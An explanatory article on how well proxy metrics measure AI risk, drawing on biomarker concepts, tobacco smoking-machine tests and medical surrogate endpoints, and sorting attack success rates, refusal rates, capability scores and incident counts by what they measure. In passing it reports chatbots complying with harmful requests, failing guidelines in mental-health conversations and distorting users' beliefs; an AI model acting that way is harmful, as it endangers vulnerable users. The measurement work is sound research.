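# How well proxy metrics measure the risk of AI systems: exposure, susceptibility, intermediate effects and outcomes

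## What risk is and how proxies stand in for it

A proxy metric is a quantity measured in place of the one that matters, because it is cheaper, faster or safer to measure. Most of what developers and regulators know about the risk of AI comes from proxy metrics. These metrics measure how often testers posing as attackers get a model to misbehave, how models score on tests of dangerous skills, how often models misbehave in ordinary use, and how many incidents people report. All of them are connected to harm to people, some more closely than others, but a fall in any one of them does not necessarily mean a fall in harm.

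People use proxies because harm itself is often impractical to measure. Some harms are so rare that years can pass without one, though a single case would be a disaster. Others take decades to appear, as lung cancer does in smokers. It would also be unacceptable to wait for several mass-casualty attacks in order to estimate how often they happen. For AI, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the uncertainty about risk to the lack of historical data and to the way developers make models. They fit billions of variables to data, so they have no blueprint of how the result works.

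Environmental health researchers met the same difficulty earlier, with slow-acting poisons. The National Academies' *Report of the Oversight Committee* gives the example of a species dying out, which is a good marker of damage to an ecosystem but is unlikely to give warning before the damage is substantial. Weis, Balshaw and colleagues (2005), in *Personalized Exposure Assessment*, point out that studies of human disease have the same weakness when researchers wait for tumours and deaths, because by then there is little chance to change the result. Researchers therefore look for something they can measure earlier, and then have to work out what it indicates about the eventual outcome.

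### Risk and hazard

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Touzet and colleagues take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international product-safety standards are based. The EU's AI Act uses the same definition, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. Touzet and colleagues also cite an older version by the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who asked what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Their version has the advantage of making the analyst name the harm before quantifying it.

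The number must also refer to a population and a period. *Recent Studies on DNA Adducts Resulting from Human Exposure to Tobacco Smoke* (Ma, Stepanov and Hecht, 2019) reports that in the United States, 24% of male smokers and 11% of female smokers would die of lung cancer over their lifetimes if nothing else killed them first. That is a statement of risk for at least one harm. A ratio is less informative because it leaves out the baseline rate. *Hazard and Risk*, a guide from Canada's occupational health centre (CCOHS), gives the sample statement that smokers are 12 times as likely as non-smokers to die of lung cancer. If one non-smoker in 1,000 died of it, 12 smokers in 1,000 would; if one in 100,000 did, 12 in 100,000 would. Smokers' risk is a hundred times higher in the first case, although the ratio is the same.

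A hazard is a property that could cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. Chemists define it this way in IUPAC's *hazard* entry, as a set of inherent properties that can do damage depending on the degree of exposure. Cigarettes in a locked warehouse are as carcinogenic as those in a shop, but they don't give anyone cancer because nobody smokes them. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applies the distinction to a language model, where the hazard is that its answers encode bias against some groups. To state the risk, Khlaaf adds a severity ("critical" in the example, meaning possible physical or mental injury to multiple people) and a likelihood (between one in a thousand and one in ten). Touzet and colleagues make a related complaint that published AI risk estimates mostly measure what models can do. Capabilities are sources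 of risk, so a capability score is one input to a risk estimate.

### Markers of exposure, effect and susceptibility

Environmental health has a scheme for measuring points along the path from a hazard to a harm. Frederica Perera and Bernard Weinstein of Columbia University proposed the main categories in the early 1980s, according to *Signs of the Times*, a history of the field. The US National Research Council's Committee on Biological Markers published the version that became standard in *Biological markers in environmental health research* (1987).

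The committee distinguished three classes of biological marker. A marker of exposure is a foreign substance in the body, a substance the body has made from it, or the product of its reaction with a molecule or cell. A marker of effect is a measurable change in the body that, depending on its size, amounts to a possible or established impairment or disease. A marker of susceptibility indicates an inborn or acquired limit on the body's ability to cope with the exposure.

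The National Research Council's *Environmental Epidemiology, Volume 1* (1991) describes the path in more detail. External exposure leads to an internal dose, the amount that gets into the body. Part of that becomes the biologically effective dose, the amount that reaches and reacts with the tissue, cell or molecule where damage begins. Early biological effects follow, then altered structure or function, then clinical disease. Susceptibility can speed or slow any of these steps.

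Adding markers of prognosis after diagnosis gives seven points, and *Biomarkers in clinical epidemiology studies* counts 21 possible pairs among them. The link between each pair has to be tested separately. A marker can be strongly linked to a nearby point but only weakly to a distant one, which is why the National Academies committee wanted researchers to validate markers both backward to the exposure and forward to the effect. Some markers are useful even though they pass only one of these tests. For example, polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs, a class of industrial chemical) in breast milk show who has been exposed to the chemicals, though their relation to disease is hard to establish.

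The classes also overlap. Lead causes a chemical change in red blood cells. This change is an effect, but in some clinical situations it is a better guide to the total lead in the body than the amount of lead in the blood, which seems the obvious measure of exposure. The committee therefore advised sorting markers by how people assess and use them, and warned against treating the classes as separate mechanisms.

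### Tobacco smoke from cigarette to cancer

Researchers can measure something at nearly every step with tobacco smoke. They have characterized more than 7,000 chemicals in it. A questionnaire about cigarettes per day gives a rough figure for external exposure. Laboratories measure internal dose by testing urine for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, or NNAL, which it makes from the tobacco-specific carcinogen NNK. Ma and colleagues have linked both to lung cancer risk independently of how heavily and how long a person has smoked. Cotinine and NNAL show that the smoke got into the body, but not what it did to DNA.

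Some smoke chemicals bind to DNA, either directly or after enzymes have turned them into reactive forms. The bound products, called DNA adducts, are markers of biologically effective dose. Ma's group found that one family of tobacco-related adducts averaged 12 picomoles per milligram of DNA in cells rinsed from smokers' mouths, compared with 0.23 in non-smokers. Enzymes repair some of this damage, but the adducts that remain can make a cell miscopy its DNA. If the error falls in a gene such as *p53* or *RAS*, the cell can lose normal control of its growth. A mutation in one of those genes is a marker of early effect.

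One marker of altered structure is excess DNA in cells. The National Research Council reports that such cells were associated with a higher risk of disease among workers exposed to 2-naphthylamine, a bladder carcinogen also found in tobacco smoke. The path ends with a diagnosable tumour, and often with death.

One marker of susceptibility is the gene for CYP2A6, the main enzyme that breaks down nicotine. Smokers with forms of the gene that make the enzyme less active have a lower risk of lung cancer. Ma and colleagues group this marker with the measures of carcinogen uptake, so this susceptibility acts near the start of the path. Differences in DNA repair would act further along.

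The early markers vary a good deal in how well they predict cancer. *Association between Metabolites and the Risk of Lung Cancer* pooled observational studies and found that people with more NNAL in their urine had a higher risk of lung cancer. It found no such association for urine markers of crotonaldehyde, ethylene oxide, acrolein and benzene, although all four are validated measures of exposure to those chemicals. These null results apply only to lung cancer. Benzene is a well-known cause of leukaemia, so whether a marker predicts a disease has to be established separately for each one.

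Adducts lie nearer to cancer. Ma's group found that their median level was 6.6 times as high in 30 smokers with head and neck cancer as in 35 smokers without it. But the patients already had cancer when they gave their samples, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the adducts would have predicted it.

### The same terms for AI

Most of this vocabulary carries over to AI with small changes. Exposure becomes the number of opportunities for harm to occur: conversations, users, miles driven by an autonomous car, attempts at misuse. An outcome is the harm itself, such as an injury, a death, a financial loss or a completed attack. An intermediate effect is a change on the way to harm that is not yet harm, for example a usable answer to a dangerous question, or a gain in an attacker's ability. The 1987 class of effect markers covered everything from the first small change to overt disease.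 For AI it helps to keep intermediate effects and outcomes apart, because so much testing stops at the former. (Medicine has a name for an intermediate measure that replaces an outcome in judging whether a treatment works, a surrogate endpoint.)

Susceptibility is how readily a given exposure turns into an effect. In toxicology, it is a property of the organism. With AI, it may be a property of the system, the user or society. A model may readily comply with harmful requests, a user in distress may be quick to act on bad advice, and hospitals may run unpatched software. A company can make its model less susceptible without changing the susceptibility of users or society, so the term is only informative when it is clear whose susceptibility is meant.

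### Precise measures of the wrong thing

Even when we know where on the path a measure lies, we still need to know how well it measures what is there. Three terms from measurement theory help. A construct is the general idea of interest, such as "how much nicotine smokers take in". An estimand is the exact quantity that a number should estimate, such as the average amount of nicotine that men in Kyoto who smoke a certain brand absorb in a day. An instrument is whatever produces the number, such as a urine test, a questionnaire or a machine. Many disputes about a metric turn out to be about the estimand, which nobody had written down.

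Reliability is the consistency of an instrument's readings when the quantity stays the same. Validity is how far the readings support the conclusion that someone draws from them. A simple equation separates the two:

M = T + B + E

Here M is the reading, T is the true value of the estimand, B is a systematic error and E is a random error that averages zero. With n independent readings, the average squared error of their mean is B² + σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the random error. More readings shrink only the second term. Suppose a smoker gets 1.0 milligram of nicotine from a cigarette, while a machine reads 0.1 with a random error of about 0.01. Averaging a hundred runs reduces the random error to about 0.001, but the mean is still about 0.9 milligrams too low.

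The cigarette industry used a machine of this kind for decades. Under the Cambridge Filter Method, the machine drew a two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute until the cigarette had burned to a set length. In 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told manufacturers that they could generally publish the resulting tar and nicotine figures. It withdrew that guidance in a notice in the Federal Register (2008). According to the notice, the FTC had wanted a uniform method for comparing brands and had never meant the test to replicate human smoking. When it issued the guidance, most health officials believed that less tar would mean less lung cancer.

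Smokers, however, adjust to a weaker cigarette by taking bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs. Some also cover the tiny ventilation holes in the filter, which dilute the smoke and which the machine left open. *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake* (Nakazawa, Shigeta and Ozasa, 2004) measured urinary cotinine in 458 Japanese men. The strongest group of brands had on average 11 times the machine-measured nicotine of the weakest, but the men who smoked the strongest brands had less than twice the cotinine of those who smoked the weakest (1,010 nanograms per milligram of creatinine against 535). Both groups smoked about the same number of cigarettes a day.

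The error grew as the cigarettes got weaker, because the weakness itself caused people to smoke differently. It therefore distorted comparisons between brands, whereas an error that was the same for every brand would have cancelled when one brand's figure was subtracted from another's. The label was most misleading for the most heavily dependent smokers. Among lightly dependent men, those who smoked the weakest brands had 32% of the cotinine of those who smoked the strongest, while among heavily dependent men the figure was 85%.

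Machine-measured tar and nicotine in cigarettes fell dramatically after 1966, but a national panel of experts reviewed the evidence, including deaths from smoking-related disease, and found no sign that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. When the FTC asked for comments on its proposal, the four big US manufacturers defended the machine test, arguing partly that a uniform method serves the public and that without one each company would choose its own. This is a fair argument for the test's reliability, but it doesn't answer the objection about its validity.

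*Mandated lowering of toxicants in cigarette smoke* (Burns, Dybing and colleagues, 2008), a proposal from a World Health Organization study group, reports that setting smoking machines to puff harder, with the filter's ventilation holes blocked, also failed to give valid estimates of human exposure, because each setting gives a single result while people smoke in different ways. Markers measured in smokers' bodies were not a ready replacement, because they reflect differences between the people who choose each product as well as differences between the products. In 2008, none of these markers had been validated as an independent predictor of differences in disease risk between products.

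Biological assays also have validity problems. Ma and colleagues note that antibody-based methods measure one adduct, from the carcinogen benzo[a]pyrene, at roughly 1,000 times the level in lung tissue that mass spectrometry does. The samples came from different people, but the gap was so large that the researchers suspected false positives.

The WHO group proposed keeping the smoking machine but using it to estimate something different. It recommended legal limits on nine toxicants per milligram of nicotine in the smoke, measured under standard conditions, and a ban on telling consumers any of the results. Used this way, the machine measures a hazard, which is a property of the product, reasonably well. When the same readings were printed on packets, smokers had used them to judge their own exposure, which the readings never validly measured.

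## Sorting AI safety metrics by what they measure

A smoking machine measures a property of the cigarette fairly well but measures a smoker's intake badly. AI risk metrics raise the same problem, so before asking how accurate a metric is, we need to know which step between the system and the harm it measures. We can write these steps as factors multiplied together. Each metric then corresponds to one factor, several, or none.

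### Expected harm as a product

For one kind of harm over one period:

expected harm = N × a × p × q × s

Here N is the number of opportunities, such as conversations in a month, and a is the share of them in which someone attempts misuse or something else triggers the danger. The variable p is the probability that the system responds to such an attempt or trigger with a harmful output, and q is the probability that this output leads to a harmful event that would not otherwise occur. Finally, s is the average severity of such an event, in deaths, dollars or some other unit.

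A hypothetical chatbot has 10 million conversations a month. Users seek harmful help in one of every 10,000, or 1,000 conversations, and the model gives a usable answer in 10% of those, or 100. If 1% of these answers lead to an additional harmful event, the expected number is one event a month. At an average loss of $200,000 per event, the expected harm is $200,000 a month. If the events happen independently, about 37% of months would pass without one.

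Each factor depends on the ones before it. The 10% applies only to conversations in which someone seeks harmful help, and the 1% only to answers the model gave. We need a separate product for each route to harm, because a phishing email and a question about a pathogen have little in common at any step. We can then add the products.

The formula covers accidents as well as misuse. For a coding agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files, an opportunity is a task, a trigger is a task in which that mistake is possible, and the harmful output is the deletion. The output and the harm are almost the same event, so q is close to one unless the files are backed up.

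*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter formula for misuse. It multiplies the number of attack attempts a year by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI. The number of attempts corresponds to N × a, and the probability of success covers both p and q.

Subtracting one world's harm from the other's captures any increase AI causes in the number of attacks, their success rate or the damage each one does. The five-factor version is more awkward when AI doubles the damage from an attack that would have happened anyway, because we have to count the extra damage as a separate event.

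Anterola's group also breaks the probability of success into phases. When an attacker has to complete every phase, the probabilities multiply. When either of two routes is enough, such as phishing or a software vulnerability, the attacker fails only if both fail. If each route has a 20% chance of success, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. So q can take many steps to calculate, and it is often the factor with the least data behind it.

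### Where the common metrics belong

The placements in this table, and the arguments for them, are original analysis except where a source is named.

| Metric | Factor in the product | Kind of measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage counts (users, conversations, miles) | N | Exposure | How many opportunities are dangerous |
| Prevalence counts (users in crisis, attempts at misuse) | a as a share, N × a as a number | Exposure | How the system responds |
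| Capability scores | No single factor; capability can affect all five | Hazard | Whether anyone attempts misuse, and whether safeguards stop them |
| Attack success rate | p, for the testers' attacks | Susceptibility of the system | Real attackers' methods, and everything after the output |
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | Roughly 1 − p | Susceptibility of the system | Whether the remaining answers are usable |
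| Misbehaviour rate in production | p per trigger, a × p per conversation | Susceptibility of the system per trigger; frequency of an intermediate effect per conversation | Everything after the output |
| User vulnerability | Mainly q | Susceptibility of the user | How often the system misbehaves |
| Strength of society's defences | q and s | Susceptibility of society | How often the system misbehaves |
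| Uplift | Part of q | Intermediate effect | Whether people use the added ability to do harm |
| Incident counts | N × a × p × q, as far as people notice and report | Outcome | Unreported events, and whether they would have happened anyway |
| Losses | The whole product, with the same limits | Outcome | Unreported losses, and harms without a price |

Misbehaviour rates in production can be hard to interpret because they have two possible denominators. The invented chatbot misbehaves in 10% of the conversations that seek harmful help but in only 1 in 100,000 of all conversations. The second figure looks much more reassuring, mostly because few people ask for harmful help.

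OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both figures measure prevalence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is over 1.2 million people.

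OpenAI also estimated how often the model's responses fell short of the company's guidelines. After an update, the failure rate in production fell by 65% both for conversations about severe mental health symptoms and for those about suicide and self-harm. On difficult test conversations, it fell by 89% for severe mental health symptoms (from 73% to 8%) and by 61% for suicide and self-harm (from 23% to 9%). The test results therefore overstated the improvement in production for severe mental health symptoms but were close to it for suicide and self-harm.

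OpenAI warned that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, because it had picked cases likely to go wrong. Even the production figures estimate only p. They don't show how many users came to harm, or how many would have done so without the chatbot.

Refusal rates measure p less directly than they seem to. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, it complies in some way with the other 10%, but some of those answers may be vague or wrong, so the share of usable answers could be much lower than 10%.

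Incident and loss figures are the closest to actual harm, but they depend on what gets reported. Anterola and colleagues use ordinary cybercrime as an example. The FBI's complaint centre recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, while an estimate from early 2026 put worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figures cover different territories and costs, so dividing one by the other does not give the share of losses that is reported. Anterola and colleagues treat the reported losses as a lower bound, and neither figure shows how much AI adds to the damage.

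### Attack success as susceptibility or effect

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack success rate as the share of attacks that a judge counts as having produced an undesirable behaviour. Where this rate belongs among the biological markers depends on which party we treat as the host, the organism that the exposure acts on. With tobacco the host is clearly the smoker, but with AI there are two candidates.

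The attack success rate measures the AI system's susceptibility if that system is the host, because the attacker's prompt is then the exposure and the harmful answer is the effect. If the host is the person who eventually gets hurt, a successful attack is an intermediate effect. The harmful answer is then only a step on the way to the injury, much as a DNA adduct is a step on the way to a tumour.

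Separating the rate from the count resolves most of the difficulty. In the baseline example, the 10% rate is the system's susceptibility, and the count of 100 usable answers measures intermediate effects. A developer who wants to know which of two models better resists a given set of attacks only needs a valid comparison of their susceptibility, but one who claims that fewer people will get hurt also needs evidence about the later steps.

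A third reading, from Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, is that adversarial testing can measure how hard it is for a person to misuse a system. That would require a different metric, such as hours of work per success. If one model could be misused after five minutes of trying and another only after a week, a success rate with no time limit would rank them equally.

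### Capability as potency

Capability scores are not markers of exposure, effect or susceptibility, because all three describe the organism, whereas a capability score describes what the organism is exposed to. The nearest equivalent in toxicology is potency, which is how much effect a substance has at a given dose. Like potency, a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities is a hazard.

Potency can affect expected harm only by changing the factors in the product. A more capable model's answers may make an attack more likely to succeed, which raises q, or let attackers hit larger targets, which raises s. The model may also attract more users and more attackers. However, if safeguards held p at zero, the model would cause no harm by this route, however capable it was. A capability score alone therefore can't be used to calculate expected harm, or even to rank two systems by it unless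 their safeguards and uses are similar.

Companies define risk thresholds differently. In the policy versions that Anterola's group compared, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk depended on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depended on whether the model would add expected harm at a severe scale. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold, which concerns a hazard, without crossing Google DeepMind's, which concerns an expected outcome.

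### The susceptibility of users and society

Susceptibility includes how vulnerable a person is to a model's answer, as well as how well the model resists attack. Advice to skip meals for a day, for example, can be harmless to one person but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Safety tests seldom measure this variation, which mostly affects q.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) tested how much the safety rating of an answer depends on what the rater knows about the user. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money. Professionals invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another model then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once without information about the user and once with a client's profile. When the rater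 saw the profile, ratings of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients, but stayed at 5 or 6 for clients of low vulnerability.

Real users may mention their circumstances, which could lead the model to give safer advice. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by including up to five facts about the client in the question, but this did not close the gap. They did not validate the judging model against human experts, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The study also measured only how safe the judging model rated the advice, and no real client acted on it.

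Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million real Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment, which includes users coming to hold false beliefs or acting against their own values. They measured the potential for disempowerment separately from signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted appeared in 0.048%, but this count also included conversations with only moderate potential.

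Disempowerment potential and the share of cases in which it was realized both tended to rise with the user's vulnerability. This is rare evidence about user susceptibility from a deployed system, but the same model rated vulnerability and disempowerment from the same transcripts, so some of the association may come from how it rates. Sharma and colleagues regard their counts of actual distortion as a probable lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may never return to say so. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, so approval ratings are a poor proxy for this harm.

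Society's defences are harder still to measure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors are to 24 risks. These ratings can show where experts expect trouble, but a 4 doesn't correspond to any particular value of q. Direct measures would include how quickly hospitals install security updates and what share of fraudulent payments banks stop.

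### Other ways of sorting

Several researchers have proposed their own schemes, and not all of them use "exposure" in the same sense. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from air pollution research between ambient exposure, which is the pollution in the shared environment, and personal exposure, which is what an individual takes in. For AI, personal exposure is deliberate use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure includes algorithms that rank the news, decide insurance claims or sort patients in an emergency department.

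Someone who never uses AI can therefore still be exposed to it. Counts of users or conversations leave out this part of N. For this ambient exposure, the opportunities would be decisions made about people, or people subject to a system's decisions.

Measuring personal exposure also takes more than counting users, because a single usage figure would hide differences in how people use AI. Parikh's group would record people's access to AI, which tools they use, how intensively, for what purpose and how much they depend on them. In a survey of 1,163 US adults that the group analysed, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but only 17% used AI for health. Health use was 30% among Black adults and 9% among Hispanic adults, though these subgroups were small.

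Company logs cannot fill the gap, because they cover only people who use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. They found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes. As an example of the missing research, they outline a study that would follow teenagers with no previous diagnosis of depression for 12 months, tracking their chatbot use through questionnaires and app logs and recording who became depressed. The researchers would have to account for teenagers turning to chatbots because they were already becoming unhappy.

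They also describe where the analogy with pollution fails. AI can improve health as well as damage it, and moderate use might help while heavy use harms. The product changes with each update and adapts to each user, so two teenagers who spend an hour a day with the same chatbot may not receive the same exposure. Conversation also has no unit of dose comparable to the milligrams that tobacco researchers can use.

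*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change with four parts, which are hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. Exposure means whatever the hazard might affect, and response means existing measures that reduce the risk. The paper's example is a system that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. The hazards include poor training data and opaque workings, the exposed things include legal principles such as equality, vulnerability covers attributes such as ethnicity and poverty, and the response includes governance measures.

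In this scheme, hazard and response determine likelihood, while vulnerability contributes to severity. The five-factor product instead puts vulnerability mainly in q, a probability. Both can be right, since a person in crisis may be more likely to suffer harm and may suffer more from it, but an analyst who combines the schemes has to avoid counting vulnerability twice. Ferrigno and colleagues' scheme has the advantage of giving safeguards their own category, whereas the factor p combines a model's tendency to refuse with the filters around it.

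*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) similarly separates key risk indicators, which are proxies for risk, from key control indicators, which are proxies for how effective a mitigation is. Once a developer has set the tolerable risk and a threshold for the risk indicator, the control indicator has to reach a minimum level. In terms of the product, if the tolerable harm is T, p can be at most T / (N × a × q × s). A capability test can inform q and s, but the calculation also needs estimates of use and misuse.

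The exposure multiplier in Anterola's model combines exposure and susceptibility. It scales AI-enabled harm according to how a developer releases an AI model, with public access through the developer's servers set at 1. Restricted access gets a lower value, and releasing the model's weights can give a higher one, because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Copying increases exposure, while removing safeguards increases the system's susceptibility, and a developer might want to control the two separately.

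In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues sorted evaluations into three layers by how much context they include. For example, a capability test might show that a model makes false statements, a human interaction study would test whether people believe them, and a systemic impact study would look for damage to public knowledge. The capability layer includes both hazards and the system's behaviour, which are separate factors in the product. Most of the evaluations they surveyed were in this layer.

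*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) found a similar concentration in 791 measures from 257 papers on AI ethics, collected by February 2024. Of these, 57% assessed the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, while 25% assessed how users and outputs interact. It found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a single component to a harm that users experienced. Hardly anyone had checked for such a link, so this doesn't prove that the measures are poor predictors.

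### What safety benchmarks cover

In a more recent review, *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring method. They found that 170 (81%) covered only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of attack prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks that people already understood. Five dealt with well-documented machine learning problems that safety testers usually overlook, such as a model performing worse on unfamiliar data. Only two had designs that could reveal failures nobody had anticipated.

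In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. At best, this estimates p for the chosen test items. Yu and colleagues recommend calling it an observed frequency, because calling it a probability suggests that it applies to real use. They also show how such scores could be combined with data on prevalence and losses to estimate harm roughly. Most benchmarks (143) used single exchanges, although many people have long conversations with these systems.

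Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels. Even when a benchmark uses a graded scale, its headline result can leave out the grades. AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, scores harmful compliance 0, an ambiguous answer 0.5 and a refusal 1. Its main metric is the share of responses that score 1, so an ambiguous answer counts the same as harmful compliance.

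Pass-or-fail scoring can hide how much less harmful a response is than its prompt. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) compared the severity of prompts and responses that people had labelled for sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence. The response was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally harmful in 36% and more harmful in 3%. A test that only distinguishes safe from harmful would record a failure even if severity fell from high in the prompt to low in the response.

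Some newer methods grade severity, though not always in a form that can be used in the product. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports grades on a four-level scale that combines the severity of the content with the likelihood of real-world harm. A response can reach the top level because the worst case is very bad or because a moderate harm is very likely. The grade therefore mixes q with s, and the likelihood is a model's judgement that isn't based on observed harm.

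*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks, keeps more of the parts separate. It rates a question's severity from 1 to 5 and gives the response a score of zero if the model refuses. Otherwise, it rates from 1 to 4 how easily someone could carry out the instructions and how much new knowledge they provide, adds these two ratings, divides by 8 and multiplies by the severity. Suppose a model answers a question of severity 5 with instructions that get the highest rating for ease and the lowest for new knowledge. The score is 5 × (4 + 1) / 8, or about 3.1 out of 5, but the expected added harm would be close to zero if the person could easily have found the same instructions elsewhere. The score is this high because the ratings are added rather than multiplied, which lets ease make up for a lack of new knowledge.

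*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports how often a model complies with harmful queries and how severe its answers are when it does. Severity alone would not distinguish a model that almost never complies from one that almost always does. Multiplying the two gives an expected severity per harmful query, which resembles p × s. But the result is in points on a scoring rubric, and *FUSE* does not treat it as a calibrated probability of real-world harm.

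## When a proxy can replace an outcome

A developer who lowers a model's attack success rate usually expects fewer people to get hurt. Medical researchers make the same kind of inference when they judge a drug by its effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as cholesterol or tumour size, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. According to *A framework for the definition and interpretation of the use of surrogate endpoints* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2023), between 20% and 80% of published trials have a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on how one defines the term. Medical researchers have therefore had many chances to learn when the inference fails.

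### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats from the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this at 27 centres. Its participants had survived a heart attack in the past two years, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none.

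The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes an unusual first stage in which patients tried the study drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) while a portable monitor recorded their heartbeat. Only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them either that drug or a placebo. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits (75%) had entered the main trial. The investigators therefore knew that the drugs could improve the proxy in everyone they randomized.

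Investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. In the final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) died over an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo, and causes unrelated to the heart killed 3 and 5. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so monitoring them would not have revealed the danger. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had killed people. According to Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I*,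 a follow-up trial of moricizine also ended early because of extra deaths.

The original correlation was real, but it came from comparing patients with different numbers of extra beats. Doctors could not infer from it what would happen if a drug removed the beats. For example, a badly scarred heart might cause both the extra beats and the later death, in which case removing the beats would not heal the scar. The drug might also affect the heart in other ways.

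### Prentice's criteria

In the year of the preliminary report, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a surrogate endpoint. Let Z be the treatment a person receives, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome. S is a surrogate for Y if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects Y. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write this in terms of probability distributions:

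P(S | Z) = P(S) if and only if P(Y | Z) = P(Y)

The vertical bar means "given". The definition requires that knowing who got the treatment helps to predict both S and Y, or neither. Because the definition refers to a particular treatment, Z, a measure can be a surrogate for one treatment's effects but not for another's.

Prentice gave four criteria for checking this:

- P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y). The treatment affects the outcome. This rules out validating a proxy with a treatment that has no effect for it to capture.
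- P(S | Z) ≠ P(S). The treatment affects the surrogate, which rules out proxies that the treatment doesn't change.
- P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y). The surrogate helps to predict the outcome, which rules out irrelevant measures.
- P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S). Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment adds nothing to the prediction. This rules out any effect of the treatment that bypasses the surrogate.

A correlation between proxy and outcome satisfies only the third criterion. In the case of the arrhythmia drugs, the number of extra beats failed the fourth. If it had captured the drugs' whole effect on survival, and fewer beats meant a lower risk, patients on the drugs should have died less often than those on placebo, but they did not.

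The fourth criterion is also hard to establish, because it requires showing that an effect is absent. Buyse and Molenberghs used data from a trial of interferon, given for an eye disease that gradually destroys vision, to examine whether losing two lines on an eye chart by six months could stand in for losing three lines by one year. The drug turned out to be harmful, and the harm appeared in the early measure. By six months, 54% of patients on interferon had lost two lines, against 37% on placebo. By one year, 54% had lost three lines, against 38% on placebo.

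Among patients who had not lost two lines by six months, however, 9 of 40 on interferon (22.5%) later lost three, compared with 9 of 65 on placebo (14%). There are too few patients to tell whether the difference is due to chance or to harm that the six-month measure missed.

A proxy that satisfies the last three criteria can still be inadequate. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an example with 500 people in each group and a proxy with three levels. A bad outcome occurs in 20% of people at the lowest level, 50% at the middle level and 80% at the highest. Without treatment, 50 people are at the lowest level, 300 at the middle and 150 at the highest. With treatment, the numbers are 150, 100 and 250. The treatment clearly changed the proxy, but it moved people from the middle level to both ends, so both groups have 280 bad outcomes. A graded severity score for AI answers could mislead in the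 same way if an update made some answers safer and others worse.

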